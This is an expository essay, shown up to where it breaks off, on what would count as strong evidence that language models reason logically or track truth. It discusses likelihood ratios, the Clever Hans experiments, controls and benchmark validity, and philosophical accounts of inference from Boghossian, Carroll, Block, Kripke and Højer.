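# What would count as hard evidence that a language model reasons logically or tracks truth

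## The two claims, and what makes evidence for them strong

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions of the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their answers often read as if someone had thought the question through. People who use and study the models disagree about whether they reason logically or only reproduce patterns from their training text. They also disagree about whether what the models say depends on what is true, which is a separate question that often gets mixed up with the first.

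Both camps could cite results from 2025 and 2026. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in leading models on simple puzzles once the puzzles grew past a certain size. Models of the same type also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, treats the clash between these results as a real puzzle. It is a real puzzle if each result is strong evidence for the view it seems to favour, and that depends on how likely the same result would have been if the other camp were right.

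### What a model does, and what a system adds

A language model writes an answer one piece of text at a time. For each piece, it runs the text so far through a fixed sequence of mathematical operations to get a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one and adds it to the end. The amount of computation behind each piece is therefore fixed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a limit. Suppose a prompt says who is taller than whom in a group and asks whether Ann is taller than Zoe. Two comparisons may settle it in a group of three, but in a group of three hundred the answer may require following a chain of 299 comparisons, where each one determines which to look up next. A single pass through a fixed sequence of operations is not expected to follow such chains for groups of every size.

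A model can get around the limit by writing down partial results, which become part of the input to its next pass. Nwadike and colleagues report from earlier theoretical work that, under idealised conditions, a model that may write for *t* steps can carry out any computation that takes a general-purpose computer *t* steps. This result shows that some setting of the model's numbers could do this, but not that training finds that setting.

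A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The method began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt included a few worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained to write a chain of thought without being prompted to.

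A bare model works only by producing text. Companies also build systems that connect a model to ordinary software, such as a search engine, a way to run code or a proof checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a theorem-proving tool that can check a proof mechanically. If a bare model writes a correct proof once in a hundred tries, a system that gives it five hundred independent tries and a checker that rejects every wrong proof will find a correct one about 99.3 per cent of the time. That figure matters to someone who needs the proof, but the model's own 1 per cent success rate matters much more to someone who wants to know whether it reasons. Search also makes success on questions of fact less informative about the model, since a system that looks up today's exchange rate gets it right because a web page has it right.

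It can be hard to tell which of the two produced a result. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that surrounding software is one straightforward reason the best reasoning models work. When the magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether something like Lean had verified the unit distance proof, he said that people don't use Lean when they reason. His answer implies that a bare model produced the proof, but OpenAI has released only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders are largely relying on the company's account.

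### Reasoning validly and reporting truths

A model reasons logically to the extent that it gets from premises to conclusions by rules that guarantee logical validity. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, whatever the subject matter. A model tracks truth if, roughly, its answer would have been different if the facts had been different.

Either can hold without the other. Give a model the premises that all metals float on water and that lead is a metal. If it concludes that lead floats on water, the inference is flawless and the conclusion is false. For the opposite case, Nwadike and colleagues take a question from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams. It asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The right answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a model can give it by recalling a definition.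 In fact there is hardly any other way to get it, since a person who had never met the term couldn't derive it from the question either. The item comes from the exam on logical fallacies, and answering it takes no logic. (It takes no great sensitivity to the facts either. A model that repeats the usual name because its training text did would have repeated a wrong name just as readily.)

We therefore need to identify which claim a result bears on before weighing it. An olympiad problem supplies its own premises, so a medal is evidence about whether the model reasons, but almost no evidence about whether its statements on current events track the facts. A high score on a general-knowledge quiz mainly bears on whether the model tracks truth, and is very weak evidence about its reasoning.

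### How much a result should move anyone

For either claim, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports it. This ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a model that has the general rule would pass a test with probability 0.9, failing only through slips. The rival is a model that relies on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the test set but does not make the answer right. If the rival would pass with probability 0.6, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 in favor of the general rule. If a better design cuts the 0.6 to 0.05, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Starting from even odds, the two tests work out as follows.

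| | Shortcut passes with probability 0.6 | Shortcut passes with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 18 |
| Probability of "reasoner" after a pass | 60% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Probability of "reasoner" after a failure | 20% | 10% |

A pass on the weaker test barely changes the probability that the claim is true. A sceptic who started at 10 per cent would move to 14 per cent if the model passed the weak test, and to 67 per cent if it passed the strong one. So two people can still reasonably disagree after seeing the same strong result, though by less than before.

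The failures look decisive in both columns only because of the 0.9 chance that a real reasoner passes. Suppose the answer format is so awkward that a real reasoner would pass the weaker test only half the time. A failure then has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, which very slightly favours the reasoner.

The ratios from several weak tests can be multiplied only if the tests are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that passing one doesn't change a model's chance of passing the next. Two ratios of 1.5 then multiply to 2.25, and ten multiply to about 58. Similar tests often aren't independent. If the same shortcut works on both of two tests or on neither, a model that uses it passes both with probability 0.6, rather than the 0.36 that independence would give. A reasoner that passes each test with probability 0.9 passes both with probability at most 0.9, so the combined ratio can't exceed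 1.5, however many similar tests are added. If the reasoner's mistakes are independent, the ratio for two tests drops to 0.81 / 0.6 = 1.35.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which rival explanation the claim is compared with. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of training text, from looser association between words and ideas. In one question they discuss, Sammy wants to go to where the people are, and "populated areas" is one of the options. Rewording the question would defeat a model that had memorised it, but would have little effect on a model that links "people" with "populated". A correct answer to the reworded question can therefore have a high ratio against memorisation and a ratio near 1 against association.

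### Clever Hans

The standard example of a missing control is Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He also seemed to read, to know the calendar and to recognise musical notes. Many people suspected a hoax, but a commission that investigated that September found no trickery. Fraud was only one alternative explanation, however. Nobody had properly tested whether Hans was calculating or watching the questioner until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst did so, as he describes in his book *Clever Hans*.

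For the sums, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each test with both men knowing the total. Hans got 29 of 31 right when the questioners knew the answer and 3 of 31 when they didn't. With numerals on cards, the figures were 98 per cent and 8 per cent.

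A horse that calculates and a horse that watches the questioner do equally well when the questioner knows the answer. Each public success therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and more successes did not strengthen the case that the horse could calculate. If the questioner doesn't know the answer, a horse that calculates should still get nearly every sum right, while a horse that watches the questioner should get one right only by luck.

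Pfungst then found the cue. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89 percent of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6 percent of the 35 in which he certainly could not. After posing a problem, questioners leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped.

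Computer science has similar cases. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes neural networks that identified objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, but failed on images that people could not tell from the originals. The networks relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

### Controls

A positive control is something known to have the ability being tested, given the same test. For a reasoning test, the obvious control is a short program that runs the rule. It should score 100 per cent under the conditions the model faces, including the same answer format and length limit. If it can't, the test itself is causing some of the model's failures. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to the puzzle study whose acknowledgments credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that this happened in that study. It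 also gives the sound advice to verify that a puzzle has a solution before marking a model down for not finding it. Pfungst had no other horse that was known to add, but he alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't. Hans kept succeeding when the questioner knew the answer, which ruled out tiredness as the reason for his failures.

A negative control is a system built to pass a test without the ability being tested. Running one lets us measure the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, the probability of passing without the ability, instead of guessing it. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* on nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks covering areas such as logic, causal reasoning and legal reasoning. They trained very simple statistical classifiers, which cannot follow an argument,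 on surface features of each question, mainly which words and pairs of adjacent words it contained.

They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy), so 0 means accuracy no better than chance and 1 means every answer is right. Kappa exceeded 0.2, their threshold for detectable agreement with the right answers, on nine of the nineteen benchmarks, and it exceeded 0.6 on a few. When a benchmark has two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to 80 per cent accuracy, so a single right answer favours reasoning over word-counting by a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

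This control shows that the shortcut was available, but not that language models count words. The classifiers learned from labelled questions in the same benchmark, which a given model may never have seen. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs that models use the shortcut, and found that models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral in particular did somewhat better on the questions that the classifiers could predict. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because those questions may simply be easier. The models they tested are from 2024 or before.

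Controls rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers have thought of. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all of them then reached for the helper. The experimenters had controlled for several alternatives, including a preference for upward motion. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team disputed this explanation, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI research rarely goes through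 this sort of argument.

### Saying in advance what failure would be

Pfungst set out what each result would mean before he reported any. If Hans answered correctly when nobody present knew the answer, then Hans could think and von Osten was right about everything. If Hans failed, Pfungst would look for a signal from the questioner or the surroundings.

Pfungst had earlier used smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen round the edge. Hans got 72 per cent of those right, against 24 per cent of the 25 tests in which he clearly could not see. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as "not seen", which raises the success rate in that category to a little over half and makes it look as if Hans did not need visual signs. Pfungst counted the doubtful cases separately and got bigger blinders.

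Tests of language models have their own doubtful cases, such as answers in the wrong format, answers cut off at the length limit, refusals, and right answers on the third attempt. Each can be counted as a pass or a failure, and an experimenter who decides after seeing the results will usually find a reason to choose whichever helps their case. An experimenter who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can bias the outcome in the same way.

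### Enough trials

Suppose a model makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is just under 0.01. So at 95 per cent confidence, the error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives approximately this upper limit, so showing an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 error-free trials. Three hundred near-copies of one question don't count as independent trials, because they are closer to a single trial repeated.

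The number of trials needed depends on the claim. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. If a model fails all 25, that rules out a success rate above about 11 per cent, which is enough to say that its performance has collapsed. But 25 successes would not show that a model is reliable, because its error rate could still be as high as 11 per cent.

Most benchmarks don't include this arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

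### Measuring the ability in the name

A test can have good controls and thousands of trials and still measure something other than the ability named in its title. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity. Of the benchmarks that defined their target ability, nearly half used a disputed definition. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately well, but the shortfall in evidence is far too large for their disagreement to explain.

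Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that its makers offered as a probe of informal reasoning. Solving one takes reading comprehension, some logic and arithmetic, and a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of them. The makers saw the problem with arithmetic and gave their model a calculator. This prevents multiplication errors, but the test then measures the model and calculator together, and scores depend on whether a model had one. Bean and colleagues would rather have the model answer with a mathematical expression and let the scoring program evaluate it. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, and object only to reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

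The choice of questions can mislead in the same way. AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on AIME is a poor predictor of how well a model will do with larger numbers.

Mitchell's group tested whether models' scores reflect their ability. They gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models a set of puzzles called ConceptARC, in which the solver sees a few grids transformed by a hidden rule, and asked them to apply the rule to a new grid and state it in words. Mitchell reports that when the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the remaining cases, which ordinary accuracy scoring still counts as successes, the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one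 that fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was meant to test. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model got its answer, so the 30 per cent is a rough estimate of how often the models reached the right grid without using the intended rule.

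## Logical reasoning, pattern matching, and whether behaviour can tell them apart

The claim that a model uses rules to get from premises to conclusions is a claim about its process. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what that process requires, so part of the dispute over language models is about what the word "reasoning" means. One simple argument is enough to show how the main accounts differ. In *What is inference?* (2012), Paul Boghossian imagines waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. Logicians call this form of argument modus ponens: P; if P, then Q; therefore Q.

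### Four accounts of reasoning

The least demanding account counts anything that produces valid conclusions as logical reasoning. Marking only the final answers on a benchmark in effect applies this account, which almost anything can satisfy. A program that repeats the first premise it receives never draws an invalid conclusion, because "it rained last night" follows from "it rained last night". In an example from Boghossian, someone who knows nothing of Andrew Wiles's proof writes down the basic axioms of arithmetic and then, on the next line, Fermat's Last Theorem. The step leads from truths to a truth, but it is hard to see how an ordinary person could make it as an inference.

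A stricter account requires a rule that applies to the form of the premises, whatever they are about. Boghossian replaces the rain example with one from physics. Its premises are that x has no Cauchy surface if x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, and that x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time. Most readers can conclude that x has no Cauchy surface without knowing what either term means. They did not learn the rain argument and the space-time argument separately, which he takes as a sign that they have a general rule.

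Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q" can do so for any P and Q. Classical models of the mind explain this by giving mental representations parts and structure, as sentences have, along with processes that respond to the structure. A process that goes from "P and Q" to "P" then works on everything of that form. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, the family to which language models belong, have no such structured representations unless someone uses the network to implement a classical system. A network might learn one of these inferences, but nothing in its design ensures that it will manage the next. Their argument concerns only what the design guarantees, so experiments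 are needed to find out what a particular network does after training on an enormous amount of text.

The form account is still easy to satisfy. A ten-line program can do it by finding a line that reads "if X, then Y" and another that reads "X", then printing Y. The program works equally well whether the sentences are about rain, about space-times or made up of nonsense words.

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a kind of search, in which a system moves through a series of intermediate states and the results so far determine both which operation comes next and when to stop. A system that always takes exactly five steps does not qualify. They find the idea in John Locke, for whom reasoning starts when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly and has to find others to connect them. One of their examples is an exam question about a report on an education programme for children aged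 three to five. The report infers that because the programme improved the chances of the children in the study, a similar one would help all children. The candidate has to choose which of four statements exposes the flaw. The answer is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children who had already received some other education, and finding it means trying out readings of the argument until one fits.

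Taken strictly, the search account excludes Boghossian's thought about the streets, which needs only one step. It also includes a program that searches folders for a lost file, an example Nwadike and colleagues themselves give, although finding a file involves no argument. The account describes the structure of a computation, so an account of *logical* reasoning would also have to require that the steps be valid.

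Boghossian's account is the most demanding. He describes a habitually depressed man who thinks "I am having so much fun", which regularly causes him to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The causal link is direct and reliable, but according to Boghossian the man isn't inferring anything, because he does not take the first thought to support the second. Under what Boghossian calls the Taking Condition, to infer is to take one's premises to support a conclusion and to draw it because of that. The condition also explains why a mathematician should be disturbed to hear that her inference was not deductively valid, while a scientist who meant his conclusion only to be probable should not.

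It is surprisingly hard to say what taking is. The obvious suggestion is a further belief, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. Lewis Carroll had already shown where that leads. In the dialogue that Carroll published as *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

- (A) Any two things that equal a third thing equal each other.
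- (B) Two sides of a particular triangle both equal a third line.

The Tortoise does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, because he does not accept that Z must be true if A and B are. Achilles asks him to accept that conditional too, and writes it in his notebook as C. The Tortoise agrees to C, then points out that he has not yet accepted that Z must be true if A, B and C are. That becomes D. When the narrator returns months later, they have reached about a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

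Boghossian considers several ways round the problem. One is to say that a person's premises are his reasons if he would cite them when asked, which would be convenient for anyone testing language models. Boghossian replies that what a person would say may be very good evidence of his reasons, but can't be what makes them his reasons. Another suggestion is that taking consists in following a rule. But someone who follows the rule "answer every email immediately" has to recognise that an email has arrived and infer that he must answer it, so following the rule already involves inference. Boghossian ends up treating rule-following as something that can't be analysed further. Others think the problem lies in the taking condition itself. Crispin Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, says that philosophers should drop it, and Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues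 that it cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference.

The accounts differ on the same cases. The last column follows Boghossian, who thinks the kind of reasoning he describes is something a thinker does with an aim.

| | Valid conclusion | Rule applied to form | Search | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A card printed with "the streets are wet" | Yes | No | No | No |
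| The ten-line program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A program that chains "if" statements until it reaches a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boghossian, choosing his shoes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

When two people disagree about whether a language model reasons, it helps to ask them about the ten-line program. If one of them says that no such program could reason, however well it did, no score will settle their disagreement. Experiments can bear on the form account and the search account, so from here on "reasoning" means applying formal rules, with search where the problem needs it.

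Carroll's regress matters on any of these accounts. Typing a law of logic into a model's prompt gives the model one more premise, but the model still has to draw the conclusion from the premises. Finding no stored statement of modus ponens inside a model would not show that the model fails to follow the rule, because every reasoner must at some point move from premises to conclusion without consulting another statement that permits it.

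### What "pattern matching" covers

The ten-line program matches a pattern in an ordinary sense, because "If X, then Y; X" is a template with blanks. People who say that language models only match patterns mean, more narrowly, that a model produces an answer based on resemblance to training examples, without applying a rule that holds for all cases. At least three mechanisms fit that description.

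The simplest is recall of a stored answer. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Mitchell uses addition to illustrate how this differs from reasoning. Someone who can reason about addition can solve 23 + 37 and any other sum. She describes a study by Razeghi and colleagues in which some early GPT-style models did much better on arithmetic when the numbers appeared often in their training text. A model that recalls sums, or pieces of sums, should show this effect, but a program that adds by the school method should not.

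A model could also rely on local heuristics, which are rules of thumb that each work for part of a problem or part of the range of inputs. For 38 + 45, one heuristic could use the last digits to find that the answer ends in 3, and another could use rounding to estimate that it is between 78 and 87. Only 83 satisfies both, so a system with these two heuristics gets the sum right without having stored the answer or carrying a one.

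The third mechanism is what Kambhampati, in his interview with Quanta Magazine, calls approximate retrieval. He puts it "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a reasoning model has absorbed huge numbers of written solutions, and the text it writes before answering makes it more likely to produce something that resembles them. He compares this to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory. He finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, since its training makes that much harder than guessing the solution. His hypothesis would also explain why models have improved so much at mathematics and coding. In those fields a developer can check answers automatically, so training can reward a model for joining remembered steps into results that pass. (His experiments on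 the written steps are a separate matter.)

A model that recalls a whole answer isn't reasoning about that problem, but one that uses heuristics or retrieval may still be. The school method of addition, for example, combines a hundred memorised single-digit sums with a procedure for carrying. It is a rule because putting the remembered parts together in the prescribed way gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. A set of heuristics that achieved the same would also be an algorithm. Mathematicians, too, routinely retrieve lemmas. Mitchell quotes a similar conclusion from Wu and colleagues, that memorisation and reasoning can coexist on a continuum. They changed the conventions of familiar tasks and found that GPT-4 did much worse, but often still better than chance.

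Pattern matching conflicts with reasoning when a system chooses its next step by resemblance rather than validity. Suppose the premises are "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet". These closely resemble the premises of modus ponens, so a system that relies on resemblance may well conclude "it rained". A system that applies the rule will not, because the streets might be wet for some other reason.

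Bubeck told Quanta that the puzzle results from Shojaee and colleagues were wrong, that a quirk of training in now obsolete models had caused them, and that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem. He thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than saying they can "only" do it for some disappointing reason. Bubeck works for the company that trained several of the disputed models, and outsiders can't inspect the training to check his claim about the quirk. But his point about dates is fair, since a failure in a 2025 model is weak evidence about its successors. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory published similar results, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever people call it. Mitchell cites AlphaFold, which is extremely useful even though it predicts protein structures from statistical associations that nobody understands. She still wants models to be right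 for the right reasons, because otherwise people can't know when to trust them.

A different difficulty with approximate retrieval is that it rules out very little. The training text contains examples of nearly every kind of step, so a defender can describe almost any success, including the unit distance proof, as a new arrangement of old material. The hypothesis does predict that accuracy will fall as problems get further from anything in the training text, but to test this, researchers need a measure of distance and access to the text, and the leading companies do not publish their training data. Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval a working hypothesis, which seems about right.

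### The sceptical argument

If a rule and a collection of tricks can give the same answers, it may look as if no test could ever tell them apart. The argument goes like this:

1. Any finite record of behaviour fits both the hypothesis that a system follows a rule and some hypothesis on which it does not.
2. Behaviour that fits both hypotheses is no evidence for the rule.
3. So behaviour is never evidence that a system follows a rule.

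Two thought experiments support the claim that every record of behaviour fits both reasoning and pattern matching. The first comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagines a test in which a judge converses with a machine by typing for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time. A very large and clever team lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one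 of them.

The machine responds sensibly to everything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does well by copying each one's moves against the other. Block claims only that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour, such as looking up every response, are not intelligent. He does not conclude that a mind must work as ours do, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms.

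The other thought experiment comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Claudine Verheggen describes it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now you face 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic asks how you know that by "+" you always meant plus and not *quus*, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits quus as well as plus. Boghossian mentions the corresponding problem for logic, where the rival rule is an altered version of modus ponens that differs from the real one only in cases too complicated for anyone to reach.

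Behaviour can be evidence that a system follows a rule even though any finite record of it also fits some other explanation. A hypothesis fits a result if the result could have happened were the hypothesis true. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable each hypothesis made the result, which the likelihood ratio compares. Suppose one system adds by a rule and gets 1 sum in 100 wrong, while another uses a heuristic that works for 90 per cent of sums. Either could get 100 random sums right, but the probability is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, for the first and 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, for the second. A perfect score therefore favours the rule by nearly 14,000 to 1.

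When adding numbers below 57, plus and quus predict the same answers with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and more sums of this kind can't distinguish them. Asking for 68 + 57 can. An answer of 125 rules out the version of quus that departs from addition at 57, but a sceptic can then propose one that departs at 1,000, or just beyond the largest number anyone has tried. Past behaviour can never exclude every such function, so how much weight to give them depends on whether there is any reason to expect a departure from addition.

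When a person adds small numbers correctly, there is usually no reason to expect them to follow a different rule for large ones. With a language model, there are several ordinary reasons to expect such a change. Long numbers are rarer in training text than short ones, and an answer may need more steps than the model has learned to take or more text than the developer allows. Shojaee and colleagues reported that models solve puzzles up to some size and then collapse, which is rather like quus, Kripke's function that matches addition only for small numbers. A tester should therefore work out where a model's behaviour is likely to change and test it there.

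Parts of the sceptical argument survive this. Tests cannot distinguish between hypotheses that agree on every testable case, so if the choice between them matters, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the inside of the machine or how it was built. Block's main point also stands. He wanted to show that no behaviour, however good, *entails* intelligence, and his example does this if his machine is logically possible. He grants that we normally find out whether something is intelligent by looking at what it can do, but adds that this can mislead us. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* explains that Kripke's sceptic also asks what makes it the case that someone means plus at all. Evidence does not bear on that question, and anyone who cannot answer it for people has little reason to count the lack of an answer against models.

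### How much a size argument rules out

Block considers the objection that his machine is far too big to exist. He takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is a good reply for his purpose, but someone who wants to know how an actual model got its answers can disregard machines that could not exist. For that question, the size of the table is a serious argument that the model doesn't use one.

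Addition is a good test of whether a model is looking up answers, because there are too many possible sums to store. There are 9 × 10^19 numbers with exactly twenty digits, so there are about 8 × 10^39 ordered pairs of them. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if each sum took only one bit to store, when it would really take far more, the model could hold the answers to about 2 pairs in every 10^27. If it adds a randomly chosen pair correctly, it almost certainly did not look up the answer. The pair has to be chosen at random, because people who try to make up random sums tend to repeat themselves and choose numbers that others have chosen.

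The argument excludes a table, but a table is only the crudest alternative to a rule. A machine could instead add two long numbers by summing the two digits in each column, adding one if the digits in the column immediately to the right sum to ten or more, and writing down the last digit of the result. This is nearly the school method, but it misses any carry that starts further to the right. Given 47 + 55, it correctly writes 2 in the units and 0 in the tens. But the digits in the tens column sum to only 9, so it carries nothing into the hundreds and gives 02 instead of 102.

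This machine needs very little storage, and it gets about 40 per cent of random pairs of twenty-digit numbers right. If it looks four columns to the right for the start of a carry instead of one, it fails only when a carry passes through four or more consecutive columns, in each of which the two digits sum to 9. That happens in about 7 random pairs in 10,000. The machine then has an 81 per cent chance of a perfect score on a test of 300 random pairs, which no table could achieve, although it still doesn't have the rule.

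More random pairs would expose it eventually, but choosing pairs on which the heuristic and the rule disagree is quicker. If the units digits sum to ten or more and the digits in each of the other columns sum to 9, the carry travels the whole length of the number. The four-column machine gets every such pair wrong, and the school method gets them right. One or two of these pairs are better evidence than the 300 random ones, but a tester has to think of the heuristic before choosing them.

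A machine that looks only twenty columns to the right adds every pair of twenty-digit numbers correctly but gets some longer sums wrong. Like quus, it matches addition only up to a point, but its limited range explains why it diverges.

Block saw this loophole as well. He suggests that a small store of conversations combined with a bag of tricks might do as well in a conversation as most people, and that programmers might find many ways to save memory "without making the machine any smarter". He also discusses a proposal, based on the work of the artificial intelligence founders Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly and avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block points out that the added condition is about what goes on inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has conceded his point. He also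 doubts that it picks out the right systems, because a version of his machine may pass if it only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while people may fail if they have to avoid it entirely.

### The Markov argument

Some critics think testing is unnecessary because the way a language model works already shows that it doesn't reason. Bertram Højer gives a careful version of this argument in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025). A model has a context window that holds a fixed maximum number of pieces of text, and the probabilities of the next piece depend only on what is in that window. Mathematicians call this kind of process a finite-order Markov chain, and Claude Shannon described sources of text in similar terms in 1948. Training adjusts the chain so that its probabilities match those in the training text. Højer argues that nothing in this process enforces logic,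 and that a model that seems to reason is reproducing approximate regularities in its data.

Language models are correctly described as Markov chains, but so are machines that plainly follow logical rules. Any computer with limited memory has a finite number of possible states, and what it does next depends only on its present state and its input. A laptop running a proof checker is such a machine, and nobody infers that it can't check proofs. The ten-line program is another. Block makes a related point about people, who have finite memories and eventually die. A finite-state machine can't carry out a procedure correctly on inputs of unlimited size, but neither can any other physical system.

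The word "Markov" also suggests something much simpler than a language model. In textbook Markov chains, the next word may depend on only the previous one or two. A language model with 100,000 possible pieces of text and a window of 100,000 pieces has about 10^500,000 possible full windows, and the current window includes any intermediate results the model has written down. Mathematicians call such a process memoryless because any earlier text it can use counts as part of its present state. Højer offers the comparison as an illustration and acknowledges that simple Markov models are far less expressive than modern language models.

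Without the Markov chain, the argument is that training rewards likely text and so doesn't guarantee that the model will learn logic. This is true, and Fodor and Pylyshyn said something similar about neural networks. But training can still teach the model a logical rule if following the rule helps it predict the text. Developers now also reward reasoning models for reaching correct answers, which further favours rules that work over habits that only produce plausible text.

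Højer more usefully proposes measuring how far a model departs from two kinds of invariance. If a change to the prompt preserves its logic, the probabilities of the model's answers should not change by more than a small amount, ε. And if a conclusion follows from the prompt by a rule such as modus ponens, the model should give it with probability at least 1 − δ. Both ε and δ are zero for a perfect rule-follower, and real systems can approach that to different degrees. Even a small δ matters in long arguments. If δ is 0.01 at each step and the errors are independent, a model completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time.

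The definition of δ needs a small correction. From "P", "if P, then Q" and "if P, then R", both Q and R follow by modus ponens, but a model can't give each of them a probability of 0.99, so the prompt has to ask about one in particular. Højer himself says that these measures would show only how stable the model's probabilities are, but on the form account, this stability is most of what one wants to know.

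Højer would also like researchers to say "inference" instead of "reasoning", because "inference" carries fewer psychological associations. That is true in statistics, but Boghossian uses "inference" for the most psychologically demanding notion in this debate.

### Competence and performance

A person who knows how to add will still sometimes get a twenty-digit sum wrong. Linguists and psychologists therefore distinguish competence, which is having the rule, from performance, which is what a person produces on a given occasion, including any mistakes. Block illustrates the distinction with Noam Chomsky's view that the mechanisms we use to understand sentences can in principle handle sentences of any length, though in practice distraction, boredom, limited memory and death restrict what we can understand.

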